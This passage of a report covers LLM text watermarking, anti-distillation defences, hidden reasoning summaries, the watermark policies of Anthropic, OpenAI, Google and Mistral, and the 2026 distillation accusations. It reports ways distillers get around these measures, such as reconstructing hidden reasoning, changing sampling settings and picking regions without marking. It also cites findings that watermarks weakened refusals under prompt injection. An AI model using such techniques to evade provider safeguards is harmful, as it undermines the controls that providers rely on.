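The rewriting step can also add a watermark. Ma's group inserted a statement such as "x137 = 666" into 10% of the traces. The tester later prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it continues with 666. With five prompts, the test detected an 8-billion-parameter Llama student in every trial, a Qwen student in 98% of trials and the 3B Llama student in 55%. With 20 prompts, it detected each student in at least 99% of trials. The three unmarked models caused no false alarms with five prompts, but one of them caused false alarms in 2% of trials with 20 prompts.

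Under the same conditions, the test for a green-list watermark detected neither Llama student, but with 20 prompts it detected the Qwen student in 88% of trials. The 2021 synonym test flagged nearly all the unmarked models, another sign that it is poorly calibrated.

The planted statement gives a strong signal with little effort, but the false alarm rate comes from prompting a few unmarked models repeatedly, which is weak evidence about other innocent models. The number 666 is also common enough that a model might write it by chance. A long, randomly drawn target would give a firmer basis for an accusation, as random strings did in marked documents. Some customers will also find an irrelevant equation in their answer.

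ADFP, the fingerprint by Xu and colleagues, reuses the mathematics of antidistillation sampling for detection. It aims to raise L, the proxy's total probability for green tokens, instead of a loss on maths problems. L changes with every watermark window, so the server cannot calculate the gradient of L once and store it. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that training changes each token's logit equally and independently. The gradient product then reduces to q(t)(G − L), the formula given earlier, plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The assumption is exact if training changes only the proxy's last layer, and an approximation otherwise.

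On school maths, ADFP gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green list at equal teacher accuracy, and it also did better on conversation and code. When the tester had the exact training text, ADFP still did better on conversation but only about as well as the green list on code. On school maths, it lost its advantage if the student came from a different model family than the proxy. ADFP provides evidence of distillation but doesn't protect against it, since even a strong fingerprint barely reduced what the student learned when proxy and student were the same model.

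### DistillGuard

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences that a provider could apply to finished answers. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 answers from the teacher, Qwen3-14B. The table gives the strongest version of each defence, and the last column shows the average drop in the teacher's own scores.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation (of 10) | Cost to users |
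|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that lowered the student's scores much, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that coding scores were spared because a program contains its own solution logic. However, the student was already a capable chat model, so some of the unchanged scores may reflect skills it had before training.

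The result for removed reasoning is also unclear. The teacher's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though the defence was applied only after the teacher had finished. Deleting the reasoning steps shouldn't make a correct final answer wrong, so the procedure probably deleted or garbled many answers too, and the student then trained on the damaged outputs. The answers-only results from Ma's group are better evidence that a student learns little maths from answers alone.

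### Hidden and summarized reasoning

The main providers withhold the reasoning trace. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning with the final answer. OpenAI introduced this with its o-series models and Anthropic with Claude 4. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have also limited access to token probabilities, and that Anthropic no longer lets customers write the opening words of the newer Claude models' replies. They also cite leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the company adds fake tool descriptions to some sessions.

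A summary leaves out most of what a careful user might want to check. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning is about five times as long as the summary, which typically comes from a cheaper and less capable model. Someone checking a proof may see an intermediate result but not the faulty step behind it. The summarizing model can also add errors. Even the full written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer, as *RECAST* (2026) notes from earlier research. Summaries do benefit privacy by making a model less likely to reveal passwords it has memorized.

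Students can still learn from a model that hides its reasoning traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from questions, answers and optional summaries. Students trained on these reconstructions did better in maths, science and coding than students trained directly on the answers and summaries. So bare answers can be poor training data on their own and still help a distiller copy a model's abilities, because another model can fill in reasoning that leads to them.

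Javaheri's group measured how much protection a summary adds. With an open teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student did worse when trained on reconstructed traces than on full ones, but reinforcement learning closed the gap on the harder maths problems. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the researchers had no full traces to compare with. They tested only maths, small students and models below the providers' best, so the effect on a competitor's large model is uncertain.

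Later work needs even less information about the teacher. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains one reconstruction model that also works on unfamiliar model families, and *RECAST* uses only final answers. A provider could make reconstruction harder by removing steps from the answer too, but a user who asked for a proof would then get an incomplete one.

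### Prevention and detection compared

Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and optimized rewriting all rely on proxies that resemble the unknown student, and on a guess about how it will train. An ordinary watermark requires no such guess when the provider marks the text, but to detect distillation later, the provider must identify a suspect, gain access to the suspect's model and ideally find a record of the answers that model trained on.

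A distiller can also respond to prevention more easily than to an inherited watermark, because it can measure the student's accuracy after each attempt to clean the data and then try another method. It cannot measure the watermark directly without the key. The provider can test a released student for a mark, but it rarely learns whether a spoiled trace made any difference.

Prevention somewhat harms every customer who reads the reasoning, while a distiller may escape most of the harm. Rewriting also adds expense and delay because a second model must process the whole trace. Xu's group suggests limiting the damage by altering only traffic that the provider already suspects. This would spare most customers, but the provider would have to recognize the distiller's accounts early enough. Javaheri's group likewise argues for defences that examine many requests together.

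A provider could combine prevention with a watermark. If it rewrites or summarizes its traces, it would have to watermark the output of the model that does so, because rewriting or summarizing a marked trace replaces the tokens that carry the mark. Antidistillation sampling and a green list both alter the choice between a limited number of plausible tokens, so using them together could lower quality further. Ma's group used separate instructions for weakening students and for marking them, and tested the two effects separately. A planted statement is probably the easiest mark to add to a rewritten trace, because it does not depend on the choice of the surrounding words.

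## 2024 to 2026: What watermarks cost the people who use the model

A text watermark is much less noticeable than a spoiled reasoning trace, but it affects almost every answer honest customers pay for. Most tests of its effect on customers measure whether readers like marked answers less, but the clearest loss appears only when a customer asks the same question more than once.

### Quality

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues served a version of Google's Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text to some live users and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the unmarked model. Across nearly 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference, as Anthropic notes. Raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Such ratings would show whether individual answers had become worse, but not whether answers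 to the same prompt had become more alike.

Sander and colleagues tested their TextSeal watermark on 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. Three annotators with postgraduate education and native-level fluency judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. The table shows the number of majority verdicts of each kind. Its last two columns show the average length of the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote for questions from the same collections.

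| Language | Marked answer preferred | Unmarked preferred | No preference | Reasoning tokens, marked | Reasoning tokens, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 | 168 | 149 |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 | 296 | 232 |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 | 224 | 203 |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 | 293 | 229 |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 | 294 | 280 |
| All | 643 | 620 | 4,737 | 240 | 207 |

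A test that is too small can miss a real difference, so the researchers checked whether they could rule out a gap of five percentage points between the two preference rates. They could overall, with a 90% confidence interval of −0.6 to +1.4 points for the gap, but narrowly could not for Arabic alone.

The watermarked model wrote about 16% more reasoning, which the researchers attributed to sampling variance. They may be right, but the increase appeared in all five languages and reached 28% in Arabic and Hindi. If watermarking caused it, customers billed by the token would pay about 10% more for reasoning and answers combined. Anthropic says watermarking produces no extra tokens. The marking step itself adds none, but it changes word choices, which can lead to longer text.

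On 12 benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 70.6% both with and without TextSeal at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.0, it averaged 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it. Programming was the exception, with the marked model scoring 3.7 points lower on HumanEval at both temperatures, a difference of six of the 164 problems. On every problem that only the marked model failed, it had used the type name "List" without importing it. The researchers reran some benchmarks with other keys and random seeds, saw variations of similar size and concluded that the watermark does no systematic harm. But a single key could cause the same error in many programs if it favours leaving out the import line after a common opening.

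Mistral also found no significant difference on quality benchmarks with its Keyrings watermark. A study for the European Commission (2026) concluded that marking methods do not significantly lower text quality.

Some writers reject text watermarking on principle. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who finds it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. The objection applies to green-list watermarks, which push the model towards words it would otherwise be less likely to choose. It is weaker against distortion-free watermarks, because an unmarked model also uses random numbers to choose between similarly likely words.

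### Why a fixed key repeats itself

With Gumbel-max, the key and the watermark window fix the random numbers for the first token, so the same prompt always leads to the same first token. Each token then becomes part of the next window, which fixes the next set of random numbers, so a customer who resubmits the same prompt to get a different answer gets the same one.

Losing variety between responses hurts most when a customer repeats a request on purpose, for example to collect ideas or to pick the best of several solutions. If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a solution, while five identical attempts still have a 40% chance. Sander and colleagues point out that modern reasoning models already vary little between attempts, which limits how much more variety a watermark can remove.

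SynthID-Text keeps some variety in its output because the server draws the tournament's candidates at random. Each additional round makes the result depend more on the key and less on the random draw.

### Four ways to restore variety

TextSeal switches at random between two keys. If it uses the second key for 10% of tokens, two runs of the same prompt use the same key at a given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The chance that they do so for ten steps in a row is 14%, so the answers usually diverge early if the model has several plausible tokens to choose from.

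Splitting tokens between two keys makes detection harder because the detector has no record of which key produced which token and has to average both scores. With an even split, averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the detector needs about twice as much text for the same evidence.

**The Gaussian copula** avoids that loss. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, keep one key and blend its random numbers with fresh noise:

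R̃ = Φ(ρ · Φ⁻¹(R) + √(1 − ρ²) · η)

Here R is the key's number for a token, η is fresh noise from a normal distribution, and Φ converts a normally distributed value into a number between 0 and 1. The server uses R̃ in place of R. Setting ρ = 1 gives ordinary Gumbel-max, and setting ρ = 0 removes the key's influence. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) merges two keys into one before blending, so a provider can still publish one of them. At equal variety, TextSeal2 detected 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal on three models.

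**Keyrings**, Mistral's method, picks one hidden set of keys for each request. With 64 sets, two identical requests have a 1 in 64 chance of using the same one. At a target false positive rate of one in 1,000, Mistral detected 91–95% of 256-token responses, more than with SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2 at the same loss of variety. Mistral's figures for Keyrings, like Meta's for TextSeal2, come from the company that developed the method.

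**textGrain**, OpenAI's watermark, explicitly limits how much randomness the key may remove. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys stays at 50%. Under any one key, the entropy falls by 12%, from 0.69 to 0.61.

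For each token, the server does the following:

1. It uses the key and the window to divide the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random scores, one row for each block.
2. It calculates how to spread the blocks' probabilities over the table's columns so that high scores get as much probability as possible, without removing more than the permitted share of the entropy.
3. It picks a column with the key, then draws a block and a token with fresh randomness.

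Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee traced textGrain's weakness on edited text to the limited number of columns in this table. They built a simple watermark that removes the same amount of entropy but remains detectable in conditions where textGrain does not. Part of textGrain's weakness therefore comes from its design, and a provider could reduce it without giving up variety.

### Why stronger marks leave less variety

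No watermark design can entirely avoid the trade-off between evidence and entropy. Sander and colleagues proved that a distortion-free watermark cannot provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. They measure evidence as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between marked and unmarked text.

In the weather example, if the key decides every choice between two equally likely words, 17 choices are enough for a p-value below 10⁻⁵, because unmarked text would match all of them with probability 1/2¹⁷. If the key only shifts the odds to 70:30, the detector needs about 115 such choices for an even chance of reaching the same threshold.

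A stronger mark is also harder to edit out. In AutoMark's tests, nearly every unedited text was detectable at every strength from ρ = 0.7 to 0.95. After word substitutions, detection rose over that range from 29% to 63% in one set of tests and from 39% to 71% in another. The change in a score for repetition between answers also grew, from 1.7% in the first set and 3.5% in the second to about 10% in both.

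The proof covers text generated with the watermark key, not text from student models. But students learn the watermark from the same regularities, so a watermark that allows more randomness gives them less to learn. In Sander and colleagues' distillation experiment, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace when the students had equal amounts of training data.

Keyrings makes the conflict sharper because it restores most of the variety in customers' answers and still lets a provider recognize its own texts, but takes away much of the provider's ability to detect a student model. Each text carries the full signal of one set of keys, and the detector can try every set. A student trained on answers from all 64 sets learns only a little of each, so a radioactivity test would need far more text. The provider could reserve a stronger mark for accounts it already suspects, though innocent customers among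 them would get more repetitive answers.

### Tool calls and refusals

An AI agent acts by writing tool calls, which are instructions that make other software do something, such as send an email or delete a file. Changing a token in a tool call can change what the software does. In September 2026, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reported that the SynthID-Text watermark changed the correctness of tool calls in tests on six models. The watermark also weakened refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did.

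Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, reports figures from the study second-hand. Under attack, the share of changed decisions by Gemma-3-27b rose from 6.0% to 23.5%, and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. These figures warrant caution, particularly because Blanco counts seven models where Lasso counts six.

Lasso sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. But the effect is plausible even for a distortion-free watermark. The first token of an answer often decides whether the model refuses, and the window before it may be the same in many conversations. If the model has a 90% chance of beginning a refusal, one tournament round can raise that to 99% or lower it to 81%, depending on the key. With a single key, the same window shifts the probability in the same direction every time. This fits Lasso's observation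 that the effect depended on the model and the key, and that changes in opposite directions could cancel out in overall scores.

Other results are reassuring, but they come from different kinds of tests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 0.7% of ordinary questions with TextSeal and 0.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Mistral found no significant difference on benchmarks for agents. Ordinary questions reveal little about behaviour under attack, and average scores can hide changes that cancel out. A provider could check its own model by running the same attacks under many keys and seeing whether the key it uses is unusually bad.

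### Speed

Marking a token takes very little time compared with running the model. On one Nvidia H200 GPU, Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal added about 0.07 milliseconds per token and SynthID-Text about 0.24. For a 27-billion-parameter model that takes 62 milliseconds per token, those are increases of 0.1% and 0.4%. A customer waiting 31 seconds for a 500-token answer would wait another 0.04 seconds with TextSeal or 0.12 with SynthID-Text.

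textGrain takes longer because it has to solve its allocation problem after the model has computed the probabilities and before the next step can begin. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's own reimplementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal version. OpenAI had not published its code, so the deployed system may be faster.

Speculative decoding creates a harder problem. To save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. *Improving the Trade-Off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which stronger watermarks made the large model accept fewer drafts, but shows that the trade-off is not absolute. A provider can maintain the acceptance rate by choosing replacements with a different key, but this splits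 the watermark signal between two keys.

The table gives the share of 200-token answers that each watermark's detector recognized at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Sander and colleagues compared the methods at equal variety, again using their own version of textGrain.

| Watermark | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
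| AutoMark's copula | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own procedure | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's procedure recovers most of textGrain's signal, but the system then produces 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting. TextSeal2 avoids this slowdown by treating each choice as a race between tokens. When the draft token wins, the distances the other tokens still have to run are as random as a fresh draw but still depend on the key. The server uses these distances to choose the replacement token, so the replacement is watermarked too.

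### Marked training data and suspected writers

Some of the burden falls on people who have done nothing the provider forbids. A company may have permission to train a small model on a provider's answers, perhaps to sort its own customer letters. That model can inherit the mark and later test positive, and the company would then have to show that it had permission. The mark also reaches people who never used the service, because it travels with copied text, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains.

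According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the EU's code of practice has providers forbid watermark removal in their terms of service. A customer could therefore break the contract by rewriting watermarked answers before training on them, even to protect an otherwise lawful model.

Watermarks could also mislead readers about how much of a text its author wrote. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) considers it a misunderstanding to fear that Claude's watermark will become a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI. Light proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected. But Anthropic concedes that a watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout. Someone who writes an essay in Hindi and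 has Claude translate it into English could therefore appear to have written none of it.

Detectors also produce false positives, flagging some writers who never used the model. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but does not help the writer of the translated essay, whose text does contain the watermark.

CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, quotes Anthropic describing a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", and reports strong objections from small businesses and online communities. Xiang Li said in his interview that textGrain can provide a lead for an investigation but cannot show how much of a text a person wrote.

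## 2024 to 2026: What AI providers decided about watermarking text

Watermarking text takes little computing time, but a provider that does it alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. In 2024, Google watermarked text from Gemini, while OpenAI had a watermark but didn't release it.

### Google and OpenAI in 2024

In October 2024, Google made SynthID-Text available to other developers after testing it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Pushmeet Kohli, vice president of research at Google DeepMind, said it would help these developers detect whether text came from their own models, according to TechYes' *Google artificial intelligence synthid watermarking open source* (2024).

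OpenAI had employed Aaronson to work on the problem since 2022. According to the newsletter God of Prompt, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company withheld its watermark partly because of false positives and the risk to its competitive position. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* adds the concerns that users could get around the mark and that it could affect non-English writers. People who use ChatGPT to improve their English would submit marked text more often than native speakers.

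These concerns were all about marking text for readers. None of them had to do with distillation, and neither did the law that changed OpenAI's position.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December for systems already on the market. The EU's AI Office also gained enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*.

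The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June with practical steps for meeting the duty. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). One part covers providers of AI systems, and the other covers organizations that use them, which must visibly label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The Code is voluntary, but once the Commission and the AI Board approve it, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law.

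The Commission wants people to be able to recognize AI-generated content, so that it deceives them less often. Its announcement does not mention distillation.

The law also reduced the competitive risk. In July 2026, Anthropic and several other major providers signed the Code, and the number of signatories reached about 190. A customer in the EU who dislikes watermarks now has fewer large providers to switch to.

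### Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide

Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 watermark their text from the first day. According to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, customers cannot turn the watermark off, and Anthropic first disclosed the change in a help page. On 14 August, the company published a longer explanation and identified the method as a version of SynthID-Text.

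The watermark covers Anthropic's chat products, its programming tool Claude Code, its API, and Claude models offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic has since added it to older models, and the current list includes 19 models. In an earlier version of the list, Anthropic gave 10 November as the date for completing the rollout on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

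The one technical exception concerns six older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). Anthropic warns that their text may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k. Top_p and top_k limit the random draw to the most probable tokens. A distiller might therefore be able to collect unmarked answers by changing one ordinary setting. The loss of quality from using an older model might be acceptable, since these models are not obsolete. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese company StepFun of distilling three of the six.

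Anthropic marks text outside the EU because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and it says it will keep evaluating other approaches. If it finds a way to limit the mark to the EU, distillers elsewhere could again receive unmarked answers. The mark contains no information about the user or organization, so even an intact mark would not identify the account that collected an answer.

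### OpenAI marks text in the EU

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI still watermarked only images and audio. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* described work on extending the company's measures to text, in line with its commitments under the Code. On 5 October, OpenAI announced textGrain.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the watermark as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, sets out the details:

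- **ChatGPT and Codex**, OpenAI's programming tool, mark eligible text for users in the EU on all plans. OpenAI planned to introduce this over the weeks after the announcement.
- **Outside the EU**, both products leave text unmarked by default.
- **API customers** in any country can turn the watermark on for certain models. It stays off unless they do.
- **Cloud services** that resell OpenAI's models were to get watermarking within weeks, by arrangement with OpenAI.

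OpenAI did not name the API models or explain which ChatGPT and Codex text is eligible. It left the choice to API customers so they could decide how watermarking fits their own transparency obligations.

The company also published detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. The table combines the figures for psychology texts with those from a test that replaced words with synonyms, as reported by Rijo and by Fan Xiaoli (樊).

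| Text | Words replaced | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, psychology | None | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, psychology | None | About 95% |
| 400 tokens, synonym test | None | 92% |
| 400 tokens, synonym test | 10% | 66% |
| 400 tokens, synonym test | 25% | 17% |

Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. This matters because distillers often want a teacher's mathematical reasoning.

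The figures are for single passages of OpenAI's own text. They show how quickly editing weakens the watermark, but not how much of it a student model would pick up from training.

### Google, Meta, Mistral and Chinese providers

Google still uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Fan cites it as an example of watermarking in a finished product. It is less clear whether Google also watermarks all the text it sells through its API, which is the text a distiller would usually collect.

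Meta has published more research on inherited watermarks than the other large providers. Sander and colleagues developed TextSeal and TextSeal2 there, and Meta's public tools include a radioactivity test. It is unclear which Meta products, if any, watermark their text this way.

Mistral presented its Keyrings watermark on 2 December 2026, the last day of the transition period. The company says the watermark is meant to show whether a text is AI-generated and which model wrote it. It is unclear which Mistral products use Keyrings.

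Providers cannot enforce a sampling-step watermark on models with downloadable parameters, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can use sampling software that doesn't add the mark. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot's sources for distillation included GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for download. OpenAI's API settings have no effect on downloaded copies of that model.

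**Chinese providers** must follow labelling measures that require hidden labels in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. Fan says each label includes the provider's name or code and a content number. The label can survive a complete rewrite of the text, but is easily lost when someone copies the text or converts the file. A distiller who saves only the words would discard the label, so the student model could not inherit it. Researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities are studying statistical watermarks for Chinese text, and Chinese researchers have tested some of the results on domestic models in simulations.

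### Why the API setting matters

Distillers need many answers, and the US agencies describe three main ways of getting them: providers' own APIs, cloud services, and resellers that hide the user's identity. The Chinese companies the agencies accuse also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

Under OpenAI's rules, most of this text would carry no mark. The API marks an answer only if the customer asks for it, and neither distillers nor the resellers that serve them have a reason to ask. Text from subscriptions outside the EU is also unmarked by default. A distiller who used ChatGPT accounts in the EU would receive marked text, but could avoid it by using accounts in another region.

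OpenAI could therefore test a suspect model for textGrain and find nothing, even if the model had trained on millions of OpenAI's answers, so a negative result would be weak evidence against distillation. By contrast, anyone who collects answers from a current Claude model through the API receives watermarked text, wherever they are.

Anthropic's choice still does not guarantee that the watermark will be detectable in a student model. Anthropic describes the watermark window only as "a few words", and in the 2024 experiments, a window of four tokens, the length SynthID-Text originally used, left almost no trace in the student.

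Distillers also combine teachers, which dilutes each provider's mark. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek of collecting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites detecting distillation as a reason for watermarking text, and the stated aims of Google and Mistral concern the origin of individual texts. This helps explain why some of their choices suit a distillation test better than others. A provider designing a watermark to detect distillation would probably start with the API, where OpenAI does not watermark text.

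### Who may use the detectors

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, media organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups in the EU. Some companies can also use it to check their own Claude outputs if the AI Act requires them to. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organizations and decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation. The company kept the detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Xiang Li told Fan that an open detector would also help people remove the watermark by trial and error.

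*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes restricted access as a trust bottleneck, because an outside auditor has to rely on the provider's detector or its word. The paper points to research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a provider prove it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key.

A proper radioactivity test requires more than access to a text detector. An approved researcher could submit thousands of answers from a suspect model and compare the share of positive results with the share for models that were not distilled from the provider's. But OpenAI's detector gives no scores for individual tokens, so the researcher could not apply the filter and de-duplication that the test needs. A provider can do both because it has the watermark key.

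Phan and colleagues also note that providers must keep old keys, because a detector needs them to recognize older text. Providers need old keys to detect distillation too, since a student model may appear months after the distiller collected the answers. If the provider has changed its key in the meantime, it has to test the student for the old one.

### The accusations of 2026

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation in February 2026, and that Google described an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation.

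Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February, with different evidence for each of the three companies it accused:

- **DeepSeek:** The accounts sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers at the company through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query.
- **Moonshot:** The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
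- **MiniMax:** Metadata and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. This evidence is stronger than a high query count alone, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records. None of the three accused labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

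In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude only to grade answers against fixed criteria, which would have left little text to watermark in any case.

The US government joined the accusations on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios of the White House accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo. He argued that distillers can release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

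In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest distillation attack known at the time. In July, researchers publicly doubted US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some emphasized the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI followed in September and names both teacher and student models. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. But some of the details conflict with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January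 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list therefore cannot be entirely correct, though this doesn't refute the wider accusation.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accuses seven laboratories of distillation in the report: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

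### No accusation has relied on an inherited watermark

None of these accusers publicly cited an inherited watermark as evidence. In Claude's case, this was because of the timing. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the main campaigns.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
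| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot simply be added. The periods in all four rows end before Claude began watermarking its text in August. Kimi K3 was already public in July, so testing that version for Claude's watermark could not show whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

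Google had marked text from Gemini since 2024 and might have had an earlier opportunity to test for distillation. The US agencies list several Gemini models among those that Chinese companies distilled. Whether a test could have worked depends on how much of the collected text carried the mark and how well student models inherit it with the window Google uses.

The providers found these campaigns through account records and traffic. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, about 3,500 accounts generated nearly three million exchanges a day, an average of roughly 850 per account. A provider can notice such a pattern without a watermark and act on it before anyone has trained a student model.

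The agencies' three recommendations also focus on this stage. They advise AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers to make copying them less useful, and share information with one another. They do not include watermarking. In February, Anthropic likewise said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for distillation, and did not mention a watermark that a student model would inherit.

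A text watermark could more directly expose one of the practices alleged in September. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and displayed the replies as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly used replies to relayed conversations as training data. If a company today relays answers from a watermarked Claude model without rewriting them, the customer receives text with the watermark at full strength, and a few hundred tokens might be enough for the ordinary detector to find it. But a positive result would show only that the chatbot passed on Claude's text. Anthropic would still need other evidence that Moonshot had trained a model on it.
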